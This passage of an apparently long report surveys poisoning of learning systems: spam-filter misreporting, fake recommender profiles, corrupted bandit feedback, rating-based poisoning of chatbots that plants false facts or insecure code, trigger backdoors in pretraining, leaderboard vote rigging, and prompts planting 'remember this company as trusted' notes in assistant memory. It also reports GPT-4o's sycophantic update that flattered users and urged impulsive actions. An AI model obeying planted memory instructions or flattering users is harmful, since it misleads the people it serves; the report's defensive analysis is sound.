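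Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. One, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), trains small copies of the filter with and without each new message and discards the message if including it lowers accuracy on known mail too much. In a preliminary test, it caught every dictionary-attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. But it failed against the focused attack, which targets a future message that may not resemble the known mail. The operator also has to train several small filters for every message.

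The other defence adjusts the two thresholds to fit the filter's current scores. With this defence, no legitimate mail went to the spam folder, but the filter labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training set. Users would have had to sort through the spam themselves.

### Mass misreporting to Gmail

Attackers have since tried the "not spam" version on Gmail, a far larger system. Bursztein (2018) worked on Google's defences against abuse and described the attacks on his own website, in *Attacks against machine learning*. He wrote that advanced groups of spammers regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's classifier, with at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018. This appears to be the Gmail case in the NIST taxonomy, and in his account the attackers poisoned the labels as well as the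 emails. He called the campaigns attempts and gave no figures for the number of false reports or their effect, so his account is evidence that attackers consider the method worthwhile, but not that it worked.

Gmail combined several classifiers with a reputation system for senders, so the arithmetic for "jackpot" is only a rough guide to its behaviour. Combining components makes it harder for attackers to test messages against any one of them, but it does not by itself keep false labels out of the training data. The security company Kaspersky wrote on its research blog, Securelist, that poisoning was far more dangerous than evasion for one component of its spam filter, because attackers could not query that component directly but could still send mail that might end up in its training set.

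Bursztein recommended limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving each further report from the same user less weight. If a user's second report counts for half, the third for a third and so on, 100 reports from that user count for about 5.2. An attacker then gains more by buying accounts than by sending more reports from the same one. He noted that such limits had helped create a busy black market in accounts. Limits per user therefore work only as well as the operator can tell users apart, a problem covered in a later section.

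He also advised operators to compare each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and to release it only if it correctly classifies a trusted collection of attacks and normal mail. The collection needs to include rare but important mail, such as bids from small suppliers, or the test will miss focused attacks, as RONI did.

A sensible design lets a "not spam" click change the reporter's own mailbox at once, but changes the shared filter only after many established accounts send similar reports. Reports from new accounts can have little weight in the shared filter, or none for the first few weeks. These limits also hurt honest users, because a legitimate newsletter that lands in everyone's spam folder stays there longer, and the most diligent reporters lose influence.

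The spam folder also creates a feedback loop. Nelson and colleagues observed that people rarely look there, so once the filter has learned to block mail from Henderson, few users see those messages and correct it. Having trusted reviewers or consenting users label a small random sample of blocked mail would break the loop, but it would take some work and reduce privacy somewhat.

Attackers also use ratings and abuse reports against people and products. Bursztein described how 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. He advised against penalising users automatically when they are reported. He also warned against punishing whoever seems to benefit from fake activity, because attackers sometimes buy fake likes for innocent users to get them penalised. A platform can use reports to decide which posts human moderators review first, rather than which posts to remove.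 Harmful posts then stay up longer while they wait for a moderator.

### Fake profiles in recommenders

Most recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what someone will like from the behaviour of other users. Some find users with similar tastes and suggest what those users chose. Others look for items that the same people tend to choose. An attacker can exploit both methods with fake accounts that choose some things real people like, plus the item to promote.

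Suppose a shop links two books by the share of one book's buyers who also bought the other. Ten fake accounts buy an obscure book together with a bestseller that has 2,000 real buyers. They make up only 0.5% of the bestseller's buyers, so the link is weak. If they instead pair the obscure book with a craft book that has 40 real buyers, they make up 20% of its buyers and the link is strong, but far fewer people see the recommendation. The attacker needs an item that gives both a strong link and a large audience.

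Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, trace research on fake-rating attacks to about 2004, when Lam and Riedl studied "random" and "average" attacks. In a random attack, the fake accounts rate items other than the target more or less arbitrarily. In an average attack, they copy each item's average rating, so they resemble a larger number of real users. A later "bandwagon" attack added high ratings for very popular items. According to Mao and colleagues, attacks typically needed fake accounts equal to more than 1% of all users, or more than 10,000 accounts on a service with a million users, so many people doubted they were practical.

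IndirectAD looks for a better intermediate item, which its creators call the trigger:

1. The attacker trains a substitute recommender on partial data from the same platform or a similar one, such as the review data that Amazon has released.
2. For each candidate trigger, the attacker makes one trial step towards promoting it and measures how much easier the promotion becomes.
3. The attacker creates fake accounts that have all chosen both the best trigger and the target item, along with some random items.
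4. The attacker repeatedly adjusts the other choices in these profiles, retraining the substitute each time, to promote both items to a chosen group of users.

The attacker does not need to know how the real recommender works. Mao and colleagues built the fake profiles using weighted matrix factorisation (WRMF) and tested them on WRMF and two neural networks. The tests covered books and art supplies from Amazon, games from Steam, and films from MovieLens. The table gives the results for WRMF with a nominal attacker share of 0.1%. "Exposure" is the percentage of real users in the evaluation whose 20 recommendations included the target item.

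| Data set | Real users | Fake accounts | Exposure with no attack | Older direct attack | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Books | 21,965 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.14% |
| Amazon Arts | 19,008 | 9 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.73% |
| Steam | 31,971 | 15 | 0% | 0.12% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | 3 | 5.36% | 5.57% | 6.51% |

With five fake accounts, exposure on Books was still 0.38%. The fake accounts' true share of users was lower than the nominal share, because Mao and colleagues calculated the nominal share from half of the users but trained the real recommender on all of them. For example, ten fake accounts among 21,965 users is about 0.05%.

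These effects are small in absolute terms. The Books figures are all multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests that the target group had about 1,050 people and that 12 of them saw the book. On MovieLens, exposure without any attack varied between 5.36% and 5.82% across experiments, so the gain of about 0.4 percentage points from a single fake account could be chance. The older attack also had some effect in a separate test on Books, despite the zeros in the table. With a randomly chosen target group, it reached 0.31%, compared with 0.74% for IndirectAD. Even so, the results undermine the view that an attacker needs 1% of all accounts to have any effect.

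### When real users strengthen the false signal

All of these tests trained the recommender only once. In a live service, some of the people who see the book will click on it. Many of them will already have chosen the trigger, so their clicks strengthen the link between the two items. The recommender then shows the book to more people like them. These clicks come from real users, so deleting the fake accounts later does not remove them.

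This feedback loop grows only if each click brings in enough new viewers. If one viewer in 20 clicks, each real click must lead the system to show the book to more than 20 further people. In the Books test, ten carefully designed profiles gained only about 12 viewers in total, and a loop that weak would die out unless the attacker kept adding accounts. However, a platform that gives extra promotion to items with rising click counts could easily exceed the threshold, and the loop would then grow without more fake accounts.

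An operator can measure how much more exposure items gain after a few extra clicks. It can also weaken the loop between clicks and exposure by giving less weight to clicks on its own recommendations than to purchases of items that people found through search. Purchases also cost the attacker money. This rule hurts honest sellers of cheap or free items most, because they have few purchases to show.

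Detecting the fake accounts is harder. Mao and colleagues tried a simple detector that scores each profile by how often its items occur together. On Books, with ten fake accounts, it ranked a fake above an honest user 72% of the time, so about 28% of honest users, or some 6,000 people, looked more suspicious than a typical fake. When only 30% of the fake profiles contained both items, the detector's figure fell to 61%, and the attack still achieved 0.40% exposure.

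A shop could instead ignore any link between two items until enough established accounts have chosen both. A minimum of 11 accounts would defeat an attacker with ten fake ones, but the average item in the Books data has only about eight interactions, so the rule would also remove most genuine links. Minimums do the most harm to small catalogues and niche items. Mao and colleagues suggest watching for sudden changes in how often two items occur together, especially when one is unpopular, which burdens everyone else less.

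A system can give new accounts little weight in other people's recommendations while still using their clicks to personalise their own. This puts newcomers at almost no disadvantage, but the system learns about new fashions more slowly, and an attacker can let accounts age before using them. It also doesn't stop false clicks from old, genuine accounts. Mao and colleagues cite research from 2013 in which Xing and colleagues injected false clicks into YouTube, Google and Amazon using cross-site request forgery, which makes a visitor's browser send requests the visitor did not intend.

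Some recommenders also show a few random items to learn about those that nobody has found yet. This gives a legitimate new book a chance to be found without fake buyers, and clicks on the random items show how people respond when the poisoned link has not influenced what they see. However, most users will find these items less relevant than the ones they replace.

### Bandit algorithms

A news site choosing among ten headlines for a story learns only whether a reader clicks on the one it displays, not whether they would have clicked on the others. Algorithms for this problem are called bandits, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. They must balance exploration (trying uncertain options) against exploitation (using the option that looks best).

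The usual measure of these algorithms' performance is regret, the difference between the reward from always showing the best option and the reward the algorithm received. If headline A gets clicks from 5% of readers and headline B from 3%, showing B to 10,000 readers gives a regret of 200 expected clicks. A good algorithm's regret after T displays grows only in proportion to log T, because the algorithm quickly learns to show inferior options less and less often.

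One simple algorithm, ε-greedy, usually shows the option with the best average so far, but with a small probability it shows a random one. Another, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's average. The bonus is proportional to √(log t / n), where t is the total number of displays and n is the number for that option, so an option that the algorithm has rarely shown gets another chance from time to time.

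*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker between the users and the algorithm who sees each choice and can lower the reported reward. The attacker leaves the target option's rewards alone and lowers those of every other option whenever the algorithm tries it. The algorithm soon stops trying the other options, so the attacker rarely has to act again. The total change to the rewards grows only in proportion to log T, where T is the number of times the algorithm chooses an option. Raising the target's rewards instead would require a change almost every time the algorithm displays an option.

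In a simulation with two options, ε-greedy showed the inferior one in 6 of 10,000 rounds without an attack and in 9,994 with it. Under attack, UCB showed the inferior option in all but two of ten million rounds. Later work has further reduced the total alteration an attack needs, which grows only as √(log T) over T rounds in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020).

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) describes an attack that works without knowing which algorithm the site uses. The attacker estimates each option's true average reward from the rewards it intercepts, then subtracts just enough from them to make the target look best. This succeeds with high probability against any algorithm whose regret grows as log T, and the total change to the rewards is again proportional to log T. The paper also studies a site that collects clicks by day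 and updates its algorithm at night, where the attacker alters the stored data just before the update. In 1,000 trials with five options, all of these attacks succeeded. The alterations were less than 10% of the size of the original rewards for ε-greedy and less than 2% for UCB.

*Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) showed that the stored-data attack also works on algorithms that take each user's characteristics into account. An attacker can then choose both the target and which users see it.

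Few attackers have the access that Jun and colleagues assumed, which was control of the pipeline that matches clicks to displays. They also set no limit on the size of an alteration, whereas a click can only change from 1 to 0. An attacker with bots can load the page and either click or not. Suppose 5% of real viewers click headline A and 3% click headline B. To make A look worse than B, bots that never click must make up more than 40% of A's viewers, because 60% of 5% is 3%. Alternatively, bots that always click can make up about 2% of B's viewers.

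The second option has to continue for as long as the site shows B, so although it looks much easier, it takes about 21,000 fake clicks over a million displays. If the algorithm largely stops showing A after 10,000 displays, the first option takes only about 4,000 fake views, all near the beginning. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes this form of click fraud in advertising, where a bot keeps making searches that bring up a competitor's advert and never clicks on it.

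### Algorithms that tolerate corruption

Lykouris and colleagues measured an attack by its total corruption, C. They took the largest change the attacker made to any option's reward in each round and added these up. With clicks, each fake visit adds at most 1, so fake visits add no more to C than the number of them. C also includes honest disturbances, such as building work that makes a restaurant temporarily unpleasant.

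One defense starts with an algorithm that shows all options in turn and permanently drops any that are clearly worse. A little corruption at the start can make it drop the best option. If the operator knows the total corruption, C, the algorithm can allow for it. Corruption of C can move an average of n rewards by at most C/n, so the algorithm adds that margin to its ordinary uncertainty before dropping anything.

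When C is unknown, they run several copies of the algorithm side by side. The fast copies receive most of the displays, and the slow ones receive only a small random fraction. A copy that gets 1% of the displays also gets, on average, 1% of the corruption. The slow copies are therefore more reliable, and when one of them rules out an option, the faster copies must drop it too. With K options and leaving out logarithmic factors, the regret is at most about

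the sum, over all inferior options, of (K × C + log T) / Δ

where Δ is the gap in average reward between that option and the best one.

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) improved on this in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*. In their bound, corruption adds a separate term of about K × C to the ordinary regret and is no longer divided by the gaps. According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), this additive form has become the standard benchmark.

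The improvement matters in practice. Suppose one of ten headlines gets clicks from 5% of readers, the other nine get clicks from 3%, and the site has a million readers. The worst possible regret is 20,000 clicks. With 500 fake visits, K × C / Δ is 250,000 for each inferior headline, so the first bound guarantees nothing. The second bound's K × C is 5,000, which is informative if the hidden constants are small. But with 2,000 fake visits, only 0.2% of the traffic, K × C reaches 20,000 and the second bound guarantees nothing either.

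No better algorithm can avoid this entirely. Lykouris and colleagues proved that any algorithm whose regret grows only as log T on clean data will, in some cases, have regret of the same order as C. An attacker who controls a constant share of visits makes C, and therefore the possible regret, grow in proportion to T. These algorithms protect well against a burst of false clicks, especially an early one. If bots make up 2% of the traffic every day, an operator has to reduce that share or accept that it cannot reliably tell apart options whose click rates differ by two percentage points or less.

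Liu and Shroff's attack, which defeats any algorithm with log T regret, also seems to conflict with the guarantees, but they attribute the difference to timing. Their attacker acts after seeing which option the algorithm has chosen, while the attacker in Lykouris and colleagues' model must prepare the false rewards beforehand, knowing only the probability of each choice. Randomizing its choices therefore protects an algorithm from bots that must prepare their false feedback in advance, but not from an intruder who sees what was displayed each time before altering the result.

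An operator who knows a limit on the corruption can get some protection against the better-informed attacker. The algorithm can keep trying options that look poor until hiding the best one would require more corruption than the limit allows. In *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Lai (2020) used a known limit A in a related case where the attacker secretly changes which option the system shows. They proved that regret grows no faster than the larger of log T and A.

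*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) gives a nearly optimal limit on regret for larger problems, where options are described by d features, the attacker sees each choice before acting, and corruption is at most a known amount C. Its algorithm has regret of about √(d T log K) + dC. Apart from logarithmic factors, the first term matches the best known rate without corruption, and the second is unavoidable. With 20 features, each unit of corruption can therefore still reduce reward by about 20 units.

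The same paper identifies a weakness in a common way of estimating rewards. To correct for how rarely an option appears, many algorithms divide its reward by the probability of showing it. If that probability is 1%, one false click counts as 100. An attacker who can see the choices will therefore corrupt only the rewards of rarely shown options. An operator who uses such estimates should cap the multiplier, even though this makes the estimates for rare options less accurate.

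Other results extend the theory to more realistic services. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) presents what it describes as the first robust algorithms for ranked lists, in which a user reads from the top and clicks on the first attractive item. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) points out that earlier robust methods treat all feedback as coming from a single user and do not identify corrupted users as they learn. This is a serious limitation for a website because the same amount of corruption, C, could come from one account that the site could block or from thousands that it could not.

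For a site choosing headlines, the precaution that loses the fewest clicks is never to drop an option permanently and to keep a small, fixed share of displays random. In the example with ten headlines, using 2% of a million displays for random exploration loses about 360 clicks, less than 1% of the total. Each headline gets 2,000 random displays, which is usually enough to reveal a gap of two percentage points in click rate. Random displays prevent a burst of false views on the first day from permanently hiding the best headline, though they do not reduce the share of bots among the visitors.

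For the first few thousand displays, when each click has the most influence, the site can also learn only from readers with some history. This slows learning on a breaking story and gives regular readers more say than newcomers over what everyone sees. The same 2% of random choices could be unacceptable where an inferior option does more harm than a dull headline, as in the medical trials that Jun and colleagues mention. The operator then has to rely more on controlling who can submit or alter the results.

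## Protecting language models that learn from user ratings

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer is a report, like a "not spam" click, but its effects are harder to trace. A "not spam" click changes the scores of the words in one message, while a rating can change parameters that a language model uses for all its answers, including those it gives to people who have never rated anything.

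### How a rating becomes training

Operators train chatbots on ratings in two main ways. One uses a reward model, a separate model trained on rated answers to predict how people would rate new ones. The chatbot answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. If false ratings teach the reward model a wrong pattern, it will also apply that pattern to answers nobody has rated.

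The other way, direct preference tuning, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the rated answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only single answers marked good or bad, which is what thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons supply.

KTO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of its earlier self, the reference model. In the form that Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues used in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), the loss on one rated answer is

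loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The quantity r is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the reference model, and z is the average of r over the answers the new model would now give to that prompt. The constant β sets how sensitive the loss is to changes in the answer's probability, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1.

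At the start of training, r and z are both 0 and the loss is 0.5. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of an approved answer while z stays close to 0, the loss falls to about 0.483. For an answer with a thumbs-down, the same change would raise the loss to about 0.517. Training reduces the loss, so it makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely. The formula does not include who rated the answer or why the model gave it.

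### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains the models it releases partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of a failed update to the model then behind ChatGPT. The update, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, made the model try too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

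OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail a week later. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used, and brought in fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

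This was not an attack. Sincere ratings from users who liked agreeable answers may have been enough to push the model toward giving them. The case shows that ratings can contribute to a visible change in a production model, but not how many false ratings an attacker would need. OpenAI did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, and its account does not include how much weight the ratings had in training or describe any filtering of them.

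The update also passed most of OpenAI's checks, including its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update. User trials like this one rely partly on thumbs ratings, so they tend to favour a model that has learned to please raters. An operator needs at least one check that does not depend on the ratings used for training.

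### Rewarding a false answer

An attacker who can only rate a model's answers cannot write false ones directly, so Hillel and colleagues used prompts that have the model choose at random between a true statement and a false one. The attacker gives the false statement a good rating when it appears and the true one a bad rating. After the operator trains on these ratings, the model may prefer the false statement even when answering ordinary questions.

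The random choice matters because the attacker can approve the false answer only when the model gives it. If the model always gives the false answer to that prompt, approval has almost no effect, because the probability can hardly rise. For a choice between two answers, a thumbs-up pushes the model toward the false one roughly in proportion to 1−p, where p is the probability of the false answer. The attacker can give that thumbs-up with probability p, so the expected push per conversation is roughly proportional to p(1−p), which is greatest at p = 0.5 and about 25 times smaller at p = 0.01 or 0.99.

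Real models' choices were roughly even. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of attempts, and the smaller Qwen 2.5-7B in 47%. Zephyr-7B, the model used for the main experiments, included it in 68%. At these rates, collecting 200 approvals would take about 300 to 470 conversations.

The first experiment tested whether an attacker could make Zephyr treat two invented animals as real. The training set had 2,000 rated examples. The attacker poisoned 10% of them, and the rest came from a public collection that stood in for ratings by ordinary users. Before and after training, the model had to choose between a false statement about an animal and a true one. It chose the false statement 5% of the time before the attack, 51% after training on the random-choice prompts alone, and 65% when the attacker had also added the target question to those prompts. When the attacker could write the training examples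 directly, the rate was 97%.

General ability hardly changed. In the 97% case, the score on a short test of general knowledge fell from 63.2% to 62.9%, so an operator who looked only at such scores would have missed the attack.

False financial news worked better in the same kind of test. The headlines included a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index and an emergency rise in interest rates. Zephyr chose the false statement 34% of the time before the attack and 80.7% of the time after it. Hillel and colleagues then varied the numbers of poisoned and ordinary examples and found a statistically significant effect with only 100 poisoned examples. The model still chose the false news 73% of the time when they diluted the attack with 10,000 ordinary examples.

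They also rewarded code that doesn't check a server's security certificate, which would let someone intercept the connection. In multiple-choice tests, the model chose the insecure version 53% of the time. When asked to write code, it included the flaw in 60% of its solutions.

### How far the results go

According to the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of *LLM Hypnosis*, a single ordinary user can cause persistent, system-wide changes in a model's behaviour, but the experiments support a weaker claim.

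Most of the large effects come from two-option questions, where guessing would give 50%. A rise from 5% to 51% therefore means the model went from preferring the true statement to having no real preference between the two. The 65% and 80.7% results do show a preference for the false statement, but users rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two statements.

When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions instead, the invented animals and false news had no effect with training sets of up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of the examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, 16% of the answers contained the false content. The group's workshop poster reports 11% for invented animals and 8% for false news at large volumes. The attacker who could write the training data reached 93% on open questions about the false content, so being limited to ratings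 makes planting false facts much harder.

The insecure code is more worrying because it took only about 200 poisoned examples to make it appear in code the model wrote freely. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to shift a model towards something it can already do than to make it contradict what it has learned. If they are right, an operator should worry most about the model's existing bad tendencies, such as unsafe defaults in code or a bias towards one product.

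The evidence that DPO is vulnerable is weak. The paper describes DPO's effects as comparable to those of KTO, but the figures it reports for the false choice are only 11% in multiple-choice trials and 5% in open answers. It is also unclear from the wording whether the 11% is a rate or an increase over the untuned model. These results suggest that DPO is not immune, but they give no reason to expect an attack on it to be as strong as one on KTO.

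The setting also favoured the attacker. The main results come from one model with seven billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. The researchers simulated the rating logs by pairing prompts with prepared answers, so nobody sent false ratings through a real service. One user could plausibly supply 10% of the ratings in an update to a small company's assistant, but not to ChatGPT. The paper acknowledges that commercial operators may also filter ratings in ways outsiders cannot test.

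### Does the number or the share matter?

In a running mean, the attacker's long-run effect depends on their share of the reports, so adding honest reports weakens the attack. The false-news experiment suggests that this may not hold for language models, and so does a larger study of a different attack.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, planting 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

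With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size tested, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The attack did not work with 100 documents.

The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns from examples of good answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. When they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, a given number of poisoned examples still succeeded about as often. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

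These findings fit the running mean if the attacker's share is measured only among examples that contain the trigger. Clean text almost never contains it, so the attacker supplies nearly all the examples of what should follow it, just as an attacker can supply nearly all the reports from a back street at night. If each false report moves the estimate a fraction η of the remaining distance to the false value, and no honest report pulls it back, n false reports move it 1−(1−η)ⁿ of the original distance. With η = 0.01, that is 63% after 100 reports and 92% after 250, however many reports arrive from other streets.

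The same explanation fits the false news. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned ratings all push in one direction, while most ordinary ratings are unrelated to the attacked question. Honest users would counteract the poisoning more on a subject they often rate, such as a common recipe, so the share of poisoned ratings should matter again there. The false-news experiment does not settle this, because its ordinary ratings came from a general collection rather than from people rating answers about the same events.

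The pretraining result applies only partly to ratings. Souly and colleagues assumed that the attacker writes the poisoned text, but a rater can only rate what the model produces. Their backdoors also respond to a trigger that ordinary users never type, whereas a false fact has to appear in answers to normal questions, and the model's existing knowledge makes that harder to achieve. Their fine-tuning result is closer to training on ratings, but there too the attacker wrote the answers.

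Souly and colleagues did not test whether pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training, but they found that further training on clean data gradually weakened one such backdoor. Ratings usually enter late in training, so less training follows that could weaken the effect of a poisoned rating, at least until the next update.

An operator should therefore monitor how many ratings, from how many independent people, support each narrow change in behaviour. It shouldn't use 250 as a safety threshold for ratings, since the number of false ratings needed to change a model will vary with the behaviour, the subject and the training method. It also shouldn't assume that millions of honest ratings on other subjects will dilute a few hundred false ones.

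### Rigging votes on model leaderboards

Some websites use ratings to rank models rather than train them. Chatbot Arena was the best known when the following studies appeared. Its users enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site fits a score to each model so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. A high rank is valuable publicity, so companies have a motive to cheat.

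The models' anonymity is weak protection. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers from Google and several universities working with the site's developers, trained simple classifiers on the words in each model's answers. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers recognised most of the models tested more than 95% of the time. An attacker can therefore vote for or against a chosen model whenever it appears.

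In simulations, an attacker needed 3,127 false votes to move Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first, but had to hold about 206,000 conversations to cast them because the model rarely appeared. Moving it up just one place took 322 votes and about 18,000 conversations. A limit on conversations per account is therefore a much larger obstacle to this attacker than one would expect from the number of votes.

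Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way for an attacker to use nearly every conversation to improve a target model's rank. Because the site calculates all the scores together, a vote between two other models can affect the target's rank, for instance by lowering the model just above it. The attacker identifies both models in each contest and casts whichever vote helps the target most.

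In tests on about 1.7 million past votes across 129 models, the method used 20,000 new votes to raise targets by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only on the target's own contests. Targets still rose five or six places when they never appeared in the new votes. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, where the attacker had to guess the models' identities, the average gain was five places with access to the past votes and three with only the public scores.

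Both studies were simulations. As of January 2025, Chatbot Arena's developers knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking. They already had bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users, and were adding logins and another bot test. These measures make an attack harder but don't rule it out. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) found the same weakness in image rankings. Its method identified the model behind an image with about 85% accuracy, at a cost of around $5.40 per image.

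Min and colleagues also tested defences. Suspending users who cast the same vote 100 times in a row removed 80% of the gain from the crudest attack, in which the attacker abstained whenever the target model was absent. Another defence flagged users whose votes differed statistically from normal voting. It worked until the attacker made about 20% of their votes normal, which cut detection accuracy to 20% and reduced the attacker's gain by less than 15%.

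A third defence discarded individual votes that contradicted a confident prediction from the existing scores, so it worked even against an attacker with many accounts. At its strictest setting, it discarded votes for any model with less than a 30% predicted chance of winning. The attacker still gained six or seven places, compared with nine or ten at the loosest setting. The filter also discards honest votes that contradict its predictions. If a company improves a low-ranked model, the votes that would show the improvement are among those most likely to be discarded.

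### Defences for models trained on ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* tests no defence, so the following assessment rests on how the attack works and on what happened with similar defences elsewhere.

An operator can **discount ratings on prompts that supply the answer**. When a prompt contains the false statement, the user's approval is weak evidence of what the model should tell other people. One measure is how much of the rated answer already appears in the prompt. A better one is how much more likely the model is to give that answer with the full prompt than with the question alone. If the extra text makes the answer 10,000 times more likely, the rating should have little or no weight in training.

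This rule would also discount many honest, useful ratings from people who ask for a translation, a summary or corrections to a draft, because they too supply most of the content. The operator could apply the discount only to factual claims, but would then need a classifier to find them. An attacker could try to avoid the discount by hinting at the false statement or spreading it over several messages.

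Insecure code is harder to catch because the attacker needs to specify only one small setting in the prompt, and the rest of the program can be normal. A measure of overlap across the whole answer would probably miss it. A separate scan of approved code for known security flaws would catch this attack more reliably, but it would also reject a few harmless examples that include the flaw for a good reason, such as testing on the programmer's own computer.

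**Limits per account**, which Bursztein recommended for spam reports, would also stop the single-user attack described in the paper's abstract. If each account can contribute at most five ratings to an update, an attacker needs 40 accounts to submit 200 false ratings, though the attacker can buy those accounts.

Honest ratings on other subjects may not dilute an attack, so a limit per subject could help more than a limit on the attacker's overall share. An operator could group similar prompts and answers, then cap the total weight of each group unless many established accounts contributed to it. Thousands of reports of a real fault would still get through, but a fault noticed by only a handful of specialists would take longer to fix. Some methods also have proved limits on how far a few ratings can move a model, and there are certificates for reward models, which a later section covers.

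**Comparison with trusted raters** works only if the trusted raters see the right examples. Suppose an update uses a million ratings, 200 of them false. A random sample of 5,000 would contain one false rating on average, and a trusted rater could easily take it for a mistake. If the operator first groups similar examples and samples from each group, the trusted raters should notice many approvals of the same odd claim. They must also know the subject or have time to check it, since a plausible false headline can fool them too.

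Trusted raters are less useful on matters of taste. An account that often disagrees with them may belong to an attacker, or to someone whose language or culture they do not share. Giving such accounts less weight makes the model reflect the trusted raters' preferences. It also does nothing against an attacker who rates honestly most of the time. The leaderboard attacker who cast 20% normal votes also mixed honest votes with malicious ones.

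The GPT-4o case suggests that trusted people are better used to test the updated model before release. Some of OpenAI's experts sensed a problem that its measurements did not show. The company has since committed to blocking launches over behavioural concerns even when user trials look good, and said it was adding tests for sycophancy. To find a planted falsehood, testers would also need to ask the old and new models open questions about the subjects where ratings had clustered, because general questions would probably not reveal it.

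### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

An attacker can influence an assistant's later answers without changing the model. Many assistants store notes about a user, such as preferred formats or current projects, and use them in later conversations. If an outsider adds a false note, it acts as a standing instruction in that user's conversations. This attack, called memory poisoning, affects one person at a time, but a single false note may be enough because the memory may contain nothing that contradicts it.

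Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to promote themselves by planting claims in the memory of AI assistants. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and identified 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and legal services. The companies typically hid the prompt behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prepared prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts included whole passages of advertising for the assistant to remember.

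Every case involved a real business rather than a criminal group, and one of the businesses was a security vendor. Free software packages let website owners add the buttons easily, and the packages' makers advertised them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

These figures show that companies tried the method but do not establish that it worked. Microsoft said that the method's effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. It gave no count of people whose assistants had stored such a note, and its account of a finance chief misled into a large contract is an invented example. Microsoft sells an assistant and security software, so it has an interest in presenting the threat as serious and its protections as effective. The prompts are still good evidence of intent, since a request for a summary does not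 need to include a permanent instruction.

The strongest precaution is for an assistant to read text from links, web pages and documents without ever treating it as permission to write to memory. The assistant can also ask the user before saving anything that came from outside the conversation, and record where each note came from so the user can later delete everything from one site. People tire of frequent confirmation requests and soon approve them without reading. Asking only about notes that recommend a company, product or source would make the requests less annoying.

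Microsoft advises users to inspect links before clicking, review their saved memories and delete any they do not recognise. Organisations can search email and chat logs for links that lead to assistants and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This search finds people who may have received or clicked a link, but someone still has to check whether the assistant saved anything. It would also miss instructions that are worded differently.

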